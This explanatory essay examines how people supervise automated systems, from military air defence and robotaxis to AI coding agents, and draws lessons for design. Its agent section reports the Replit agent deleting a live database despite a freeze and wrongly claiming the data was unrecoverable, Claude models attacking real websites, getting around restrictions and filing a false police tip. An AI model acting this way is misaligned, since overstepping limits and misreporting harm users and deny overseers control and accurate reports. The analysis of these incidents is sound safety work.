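| Training | Trust the system | Expect equipment such as IFF to fail |
| Friendly or civilian aircraft shot down | Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | Iran Air 655, 1988, and F/A-18, 2024 |

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its radar data showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. Four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on the radar, the captain decided to fire.

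Kahn and colleagues attribute this to the crew trusting the machine too little, the opposite of the Patriot error. Bode and Watts (2021) doubt that explanation in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for the old number would have received information about the wrong aircraft. If that is how the error arose, the crew trusted a track number that had been reassigned without their knowledge.

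The frigate USS *Sides* had the same radar data but not Aegis. Its captain decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter and held fire. But the *Sides* was not in the gunboat battle, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of Aegis itself.

The Navy's arrangement failed again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew ejected, and the second missed. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's command centre could not help him regain situational awareness.

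The Navy released its findings a year later and called the incident preventable, Task & Purpose reports. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group and had missed the planning for that night's strikes, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Investigators also criticised a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members challenging a mistaken decision, and without such challenges, having several people in the loop offers little protection.

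None of this shows which service has the better approach, because there is no count of the encounters each system handled correctly and the two systems face different threats. Some of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism comes from a 1991 training manual, written after the *Vincennes* disaster. Even under that manual, crews are to assume that a contact is an enemy if it gives no correct IFF response and time is short, a test that the Tornado's transponder would also have failed.

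Bode and Watts catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as designers automated more functions, operators kept a small but impossibly complex role, and armed forces came to accept this as normal. For human control to be meaningful, an operator must understand the situation and how the system chooses targets, and be able to question its choice.

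The Tornado's crew met none of these conditions well. The second was also missing in 2014, when a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launch vehicle was apparently working without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. Bode and Watts studied in detail only systems that had failed, so their cases don't show how often operators lack one of these conditions without causing harm.

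### Ding's explanation and its rivals

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding traces such accidents to the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which the military sets its requirements first, a contractor builds to them, and the people who will use the system try it only near the end. Confusing displays then go uncorrected, unexpected uses go unnoticed, and known faults become too expensive to fix.

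Ding's opening illustration is another Patriot failure. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and its software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. The number 0.1 has no exact form in binary, and the computer's 24-bit version was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

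3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. Engineers knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

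This case fits Ding's theory well. The fault was understood, so it was hardly the unforeseeable combination of failures that normal accident theory describes. An alert crew could not have caught it either, because nothing on their screens would have shown that the radar was searching the wrong area.

The theory's main test consists of four other cases: the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a naval collision and an airlift. Matt Jaffe, an engineer, had asked for the Aegis display used on the *Vincennes* to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused, partly for sensible reasons such as limited screen space. As a result, during a battle the crew had to work out an aircraft's direction by comparing altitudes taken at different times.

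In August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The captain had put the touch-screen steering system into a backup mode that let crew at different stations take control of the ship, and they lost track of who had control. He had got used to this mode partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. This workaround removed built-in safeguards, although researchers on high-reliability organisations often praise experienced operators who work around awkward procedures. The crew were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, which supports those researchers' emphasis on preparation.

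The last case is a success. In August 2021, the US Air Force used software from its own development unit, Kessel Run, to schedule flights for the evacuation of Kabul. The unit built its software in short cycles with frequent user feedback. When the system had trouble handling the number of flights, the developers fixed the problem within 12 hours.

Ding shows that early design decisions contributed to these accidents, but not that the waterfall method makes accidents more likely. The US military normally bought software this way, so systems with good records were probably developed with the same method. The Kabul airlift is a weak comparison because a scheduling tool does not have to tell a friend from an enemy within a minute. Many of the problems in the Tornado case also had little to do with software, including a broken transponder, missing codes and late equipment. Ding's best evidence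 from that case is the overly broad missile criteria, because operators who had tested the system early might have asked for a way to adjust the criteria to the local threat.

### Sudden handovers

The Patriot crews had to decide whether to stop a machine, but in other accidents the machine stops by itself and someone has to take over immediately.

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall (a loss of lift from the wings). The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The Airbus A330 climbed, slowed and stalled, then fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

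The French accident investigation bureau found in its final report (2012) that the airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. Holding the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady would have kept it flying, but neither pilot at the controls had practised flying it manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automation would leave operators without enough practice to take over.

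The stall warning made matters worse. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the data the warning depended on. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The crew could easily have concluded from this that lowering the nose was a mistake.

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, gave its operator even less time. On 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

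| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification changed several times, among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | An alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
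| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the wheel |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. Hard braking slows a car by roughly 15 miles an hour each second, so braking at once would not have stopped the car in time but could have made the impact less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

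The operator was supposed to make up for all this, but she had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one and rarely checked whether operators were paying attention.

A supervisor can also do harm by intervening. In 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had overridden the car's driver assistance by pressing the accelerator before a fatal crash. Cars let drivers override the software because it can be wrong, but this also allows drivers to override it by mistake. Inattention is the more familiar problem with these systems. Kahn and colleagues cite a federal review that found at least 13 fatal Tesla crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role.

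### Petrov's decision

The best-known case of a person correctly overruling a machine happened on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received warnings from satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

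Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he didn't trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar also showed no missiles. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, he had evidence from outside the system he was checking and a reason to doubt that system. Even so, he later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false.

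One success is very little evidence of how often people in this position judge an alarm correctly. An officer who caught only one false alarm in twenty would have had a 5% chance of catching this one. Estimating a rate would require a record of every serious false alarm, including those kept secret, and of what the officer on duty did about it. It would also require knowing how often the same scepticism would have led officers to dismiss a real attack. Even then, the record could be biased towards successes, because if an officer had believed the false alarm in 1983, there might have been nobody left to study it.

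Petrov's superiors were also a safeguard, since they would still have had to decide whether to retaliate and might have had doubts of their own. *Machine Failing* describes a US false alarm in 1979, when training data entered a missile-warning system and appeared to show a major Soviet attack. The United States began preparing to retaliate but launched no missiles.

### The moral crumple zone

Petrov received no reward at the time, and his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook. When supervision fails, the person nearest the machine can expect harsher treatment. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force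 of a crash to protect the people inside. Two of her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

Green makes a similar complaint, that agencies can blame the nominal overseer of a faulty algorithm. Elish's idea can be tested by asking how much control the person nearest the accident had, and who was held responsible for it.

| Accident | Control the nearest person had | Official response |
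|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute, with poor information | Investigators found no negligence |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Could have aborted the missile in flight | Board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Four minutes, during a battle | Investigators named human error as the main cause but cleared the captain |
| USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | Shared control through a confusing system | Navy dismissed the ship's top officers |
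| Uber, 2018 | Could have watched the road | Operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber |

The F/A-18 case fits the idea best. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The tactical director's order launched the missile only because other people had combined an automatic mode with launchers on standby.

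Official inquiries do not always blame the operator. US investigators concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's board also listed faults in the criteria, rules, training and planning. Clearing the crew, however, also meant that nobody in particular was to blame.

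The Uber case is harder to judge. The operator, who received three years' probation, looks like a moral crumple zone because the company had designed the car, removed the second operator and neglected supervision. But she had more control than Elish's definition implies, since she could have watched the road. A fairer description is that she deserved some of the blame but received nearly all of the criminal punishment.

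Crews can also get the blame without being punished, simply because investigators never look further. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page official report on the *Vincennes*, and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis.

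## Incidents with systems that act without close supervision

The Patriot crews and Uber's test operator were supposed to be watching their machines, but many newer systems have nobody assigned to watch them. A robotaxi company's remote staff may look at a car only when it requests help, and someone who gives a task to a coding agent may look only at the result. Designers therefore have to decide in advance when the system will stop, consult a person or carry on. A driverless car in San Francisco moved in 2023 when it should have stayed where it was, and hundreds of driverless cars wrongly waited in the same city two years later.

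### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing Market Street beside a Nissan with a human driver. Ahead of them, a woman had entered the crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her less than a second after she landed. The Nissan's driver fled.

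The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's analysis with a California regulator, along with a law firm's investigation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both documents and shows when the remote staff joined.

| Time after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The front bumper hit the woman, and the software recorded a side impact |
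| 0.23 seconds | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stopped |
| 1.83 seconds | The car began to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connected to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 seconds | The software detected a mismatch between the wheels and began to stop the car |
| 8.8 seconds | The car came to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, and to pull over to the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a side impact. The software used its last track of the object to work out where the impact had been. Just before the collision, the laser sensors that supplied this track had only the woman's raised leg in view, and it pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

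A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have had to move to pull over, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge.

Exponent found no hardware or software faults, much as investigators of the Mars Polar Lander had found no broken part. Pulling over is a sensible default, given that cars stopped in traffic caused trouble in Wuhan. Engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the lowest risk possible. Cruise's cars had been heavily criticized for getting stranded and blocking streets, and Koopman suspects that this encouraged a design that got them out of the way quickly.

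The car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, so nobody could have stopped the second movement before it began. The remote staff connected quickly, but the car was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. The car stopped early only because her body was interfering with the wheels. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait for remote staff before it moves again. Here that would have blocked a lane for a few more seconds, which is acceptable as long as somebody answers.

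Exponent and Koopman agree less about the first impact than about the dragging. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman by braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane, but the car sent the braking command only 0.25 seconds before. A human driver would probably have been too slow as well. Koopman also considers what the car did earlier. It had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. The software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own. Exponent, which did its analysis for Cruise, is as critical of the dragging as Koopman is, concluding that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven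 on without looking.

News of the dragging spread slowly. The remote staff were contractors in Arizona, and Cruise's incident team in San Francisco first classed the event as a minor collision. A bystander called the emergency services. The first internal message to state plainly that the car had moved with the woman underneath it came at 3:45 the next morning. Later that day, Cruise's managers met regulators, played or tried to play the full video over poor internet connections, and did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later. The law firm's evidence did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. However, Cruise had commissioned both investigations, and Koopman advises readers to treat them as the most favourable account the company could give.

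Cruise's remedy was a software update that would have kept the car still. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software and estimates that the flaw could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles by then. By the company's estimate, the chance of such a collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so test drivers could easily have driven as far without seeing the problem.

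### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company added these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and cars stood waiting in the road.

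The best public record of the consequences comes from a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company told the paper that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so each car stopped about twice on average. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they appear to have mistaken the number of stoppages for the number of cars. KQED's report implies that only stoppages of at least two minutes were counted. There was roughly one stoppage for every four or five dark signals that the cars got through, although some stoppages may not have been caused by dark signals.

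Most stoppages probably only annoyed people, but some were serious. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The head of the city's emergency department described her colleagues as "default roadside assistance". Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers moved themselves and 62 that its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve.

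Waymo could have ended this by suspending the service sooner. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that the company should have suspended it earlier. Waymo's representatives replied at the hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the electricity company's forecasts of when power would return had been too optimistic. Both explanations are believable, but each car that stayed in service could add another request to a queue that was already too long, as the earlier staffing calculation would predict.

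A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, and a remote worker who answers each request separately cannot easily see which ones.

The explanation of the cause still comes largely from Waymo. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile phone networks also failed that weekend, and lost connections could have added to the delays. In January Waymo refused to tell the California Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled, saying the number was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KQED reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43, while SFCTA lists the ratio of operators to cars among the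 details that Waymo declined to disclose. Neither source gives the number on duty that night.

Afterwards, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which presumably means with fewer requests. It also trained more hotline staff, introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first, and said it had improved its arrangements for adding staff in an emergency. From 1 July 2026, a state law required companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds.

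Three days after that deadline, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's Independence Day fireworks, and others blocked streets and trapped shuttle buses. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California to make companies prove they could handle large crowds before deployment. The traffic signals were working this time, and an update for power cuts could not have helped with a crowd. A company that fixes each cause of failure only after it appears will keep encountering new ones.

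Reducing the number of confirmation requests also gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes. Cruise's car had dragged a woman because it did not wait for confirmation. Waymo's change is reasonable where the software is nearly always right about a dark junction, but it makes the company more dependent on the software detecting unusual situations.

### The 2010 flash crash

Waymo's staff had hours to suspend the service, but the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. Share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour, and the steepest part of the fall lasted only minutes. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official account that September.

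At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, while a similar sale by the same company had once taken more than five hours.

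The instruction treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. That is often true, but this time high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. If this trading raised volume from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, the program's target would rise from 1,800 to 5,400, even though nobody new wanted to own any. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

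The E-mini had fallen about 5% in under five minutes when an automatic safeguard paused trading in it for five seconds. The price then began to recover. Individual shares had a different problem, because many firms had set their trading systems to pause when prices moved sharply so that a person could check for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed so many buyers at once that some orders met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and shares in a few large companies sold for a cent.

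The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash. An investor who had sold at half the pre-crash price did not qualify for cancellation and had to accept the loss.

The dispute is over how much of the crash the large sale explains. CME, which ran the E-mini market, objected that the seller accounted for less than 9% of the volume while its program was running, and that it sold more than half of its contracts after the price had begun to rise. The regulators' figures support the second point, since they show that the seller sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the price reached its low. Even so, it sold nearly $2 billion of contracts in those 13 minutes, in a market with few buyers who would hold them for long. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trading records in *The Flash Crash* (2017) and found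 that high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading as prices fell.

In 2015 US prosecutors also blamed the crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. Sarao had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make others think prices would fall, and he pleaded guilty the following year. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) examined the order records and found it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash, while the regulators' explanation fitted the data. The large sale that regulators had blamed is therefore the best-supported trigger, though it might have passed with little notice in a calmer market.

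### AI agents with access to live systems

People often limit an AI agent by telling it what not to do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent incidents, quotes the agent's later admission that it had acted "without permission". Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete. By his account, the agent then told him that the data could not be recovered, but he tried a rollback and it worked.

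The freeze existed only as text in a conversation. The agent could still change the live database, so its compliance was the only safeguard. Knight Capital similarly had a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which would protect live data even if an agent ignored its instructions.

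Lemkin and Replit agree about the deletion, but nobody has established why it happened. The agent's written explanation, that it had panicked, is poor evidence. A language model can produce a fluent account of its own behaviour whether or not the account is true, and this one had just been wrong about a backup, which is easy to check.

The facts are more contested for a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes and that it chose to "delete and re-create" a working environment, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Wang and colleagues state as fact that Kiro was fixing a bug, that it inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and that a service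 in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

Amazon attributes the outage to "user error" by someone whose role had the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It adds that the outage affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. But a senior employee told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Stack, that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

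Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both denials could be true if the second incident affected only an internal system.

The two sides' accounts of the first outage are more compatible than they seem. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and excessive permissions would have allowed it to do so. Amazon has not published records that would show whether Kiro made that choice. The company has introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would guard against mistakes by engineers as well as agents.

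Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more about its own incidents. An earlier group happened during tests that an outside partner had built to measure hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code that programmers download and run. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four runs.

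The false briefing only partly excuses the models' behavior, although a person who believed those instructions might have done the same. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still attacked. The company also found that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to hide what they did. Anthropic notified those affected, but notifying people cannot undo what a malicious package has already done on their computers.

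Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, covers further cases on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude got around a restriction. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An agent can cause trouble with little access. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Such a site has to accept messages from strangers, so limits on passwords or permissions would not have prevented this. The tip was marked as spam and probably wasted little time. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported that October. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent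 person long before Anthropic knew about it.

### Patterns across the incidents

| Incident | Instruction or rule | Access | Who could have stopped it | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Pull over after a side impact | The car's controls | Nobody before it moved | No |
| Waymo, 2025 | Ask for confirmation if unsure | The cars' controls | Managers, by suspending service | The jams, but not the delays |
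| Flash crash, 2010 | Sell at 9% of recent volume | The futures market | The seller, or an automatic pause | Only the most extreme trades |
| Replit, 2025 | Change nothing without permission | A live database | Nobody who was watching | Yes, by a rollback |
| Kiro, 2025 | Fix a bug (reported) | An engineer's overly broad role | A second reviewer | Yes, after about 13 hours (reported) |
| Claude hacking tests | Attack targets in a simulation | The real internet, by mistake | The testers, had they noticed | Not fully |
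| Claude police tip, 2026 | A task during testing or internal use | A public web form | Nobody was checking each action | The police could disregard it |

Several of these actions would have been reasonable if the system had judged its situation correctly. Pulling over is appropriate after a glancing collision, and selling quickly is fine when there are many buyers. Better sensors or clearer briefings can help reduce these errors, but designers can also choose actions that do little harm when the system is wrong. Cruise's corrected software keeps the car still after a collision like this one, and an engineer who disconnects a test machine from the internet does not have to rely on the model to treat the situation as a test.

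The Replit case and most of those in Anthropic's October report are different because the agent acted despite a restriction. A mine or a flight-control rule cannot do this, since it has no other way to reach a goal. An agent that can try many ways will sometimes find one that its user forgot to block. Written instructions still matter because agents follow them most of the time, but removing an agent's access is safer for anything irreversible.

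Pausing was part of the harm in both the San Francisco blackout and the flash crash, because many cars or firms paused at once for the same reason. A designer who tests a single unit will conclude that pausing is safe, which is usually true when only one unit pauses.

The evidence for these patterns is uneven. Sensor logs show the Cruise car's movements to a fraction of a second, and complete trading records show what happened in the flash crash, though not how to divide the blame. The number of Waymo stoppages comes from data the company gave its regulator, but the explanation for them comes mainly from the company itself. Outsiders depend on what the user, the company or unnamed employees choose to tell them about the incidents involving agents.

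Late discovery makes the record even harder to interpret. Cruise's managers did not understand that the car had dragged a pedestrian until hours after its contractors had seen it, and Anthropic had transcripts of its models' actions long before anyone searched them. A company that kept no transcripts, or never searched them, would have had fewer incidents to report.

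## Experiments on people who monitor and correct automation

Investigators established that Uber's test operator had been looking at her phone, but not how many other people would have looked away in her position. Experiments can address that question because researchers can stage the same failure for dozens of people and vary one condition at a time. Most participants have been students, and a session typically lasts an hour or two.

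### Attention over time

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to care, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Noyes describes Mackworth's "clock test", in which people watched a pointer that moved in single steps and had to report an occasional double step.

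Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the problems of tank crews. In many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Observers who report fewer signals may be seeing less well, or they may have become more reluctant to say that they saw something. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as correct reports, or "hits". It measures sensitivity as

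d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 84% to 69%:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, if the observer is more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Later, if the observer sees less well | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

In many experiments false alarms fell along with hits, so much of the decline in hits came from people becoming more cautious about reporting a signal. Their ability to distinguish signals from other events fell mostly in very demanding tasks, where signals were faint, events came rapidly or people had to remember earlier events.

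Reluctance to report can be a sensible response to rare signals. Suppose one event in 100 is a real fault and the observer's d′ is 2. An observer trying to make as few mistakes as possible would report only about 10% of the faults, because a lower threshold for reporting would add more false alarms than it would prevent misses. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy would be to report 84% of the faults and 16% of the harmless events. Among 1,000 events, that means about 165 reports, of which 8 are real faults. An employer who wants supervisors to catch rare faults therefore has to tolerate many false alarms, and supervisors who get into trouble for each one will learn not to report.

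Performance does not always decline as it did in the clock test. In one experiment, people watching three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. People also do better with sounds than with sights, and some detection tasks become so automatic after hundreds of practice trials that performance no longer declines. A remote worker watching several robotaxis might therefore miss things at a steady rate all day, without the decline Mackworth found.

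### Complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested people who, unlike Mackworth's observers, had other work besides monitoring. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

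For some participants, the monitor caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant monitor were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the varying one. In a separate test with no steering or fuel to manage, people noticed missed malfunctions very well with either kind of monitor.

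People who monitor automation well when it is their only task, but badly when they have three, may just be putting their limited attention where it seems most useful. The word "complacency" makes this sound like carelessness. They have little reason to check automation that behaves the same way all day. This also makes the finding more worrying for employers, who usually justify automation by the other work its supervisor can do.

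A person who notices a failure still has to take over. Endsley and Kiris studied this in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then making the program fail. People with less situation awareness, or knowledge of what was going on around them, took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness. The researchers thought people lost awareness mainly because they had gone from working out decisions to passively receiving them.

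Bainbridge had argued that years of monitoring would erode an operator's skill. The participants in this experiment had not monitored long enough to lose skill, so people can take over poorly long before their skill fades. In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, people also detected a system's failures better when controlling it by hand than when monitoring an automatic controller.

### Errors of omission and commission

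People who use a computer aid can make omission errors, where they miss a problem that the aid failed to point out, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who did not.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research, Skitka describes how eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at points on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were.

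| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while the others missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them. Yet they underestimated the aid, believing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Warning people that a machine makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make them check it.

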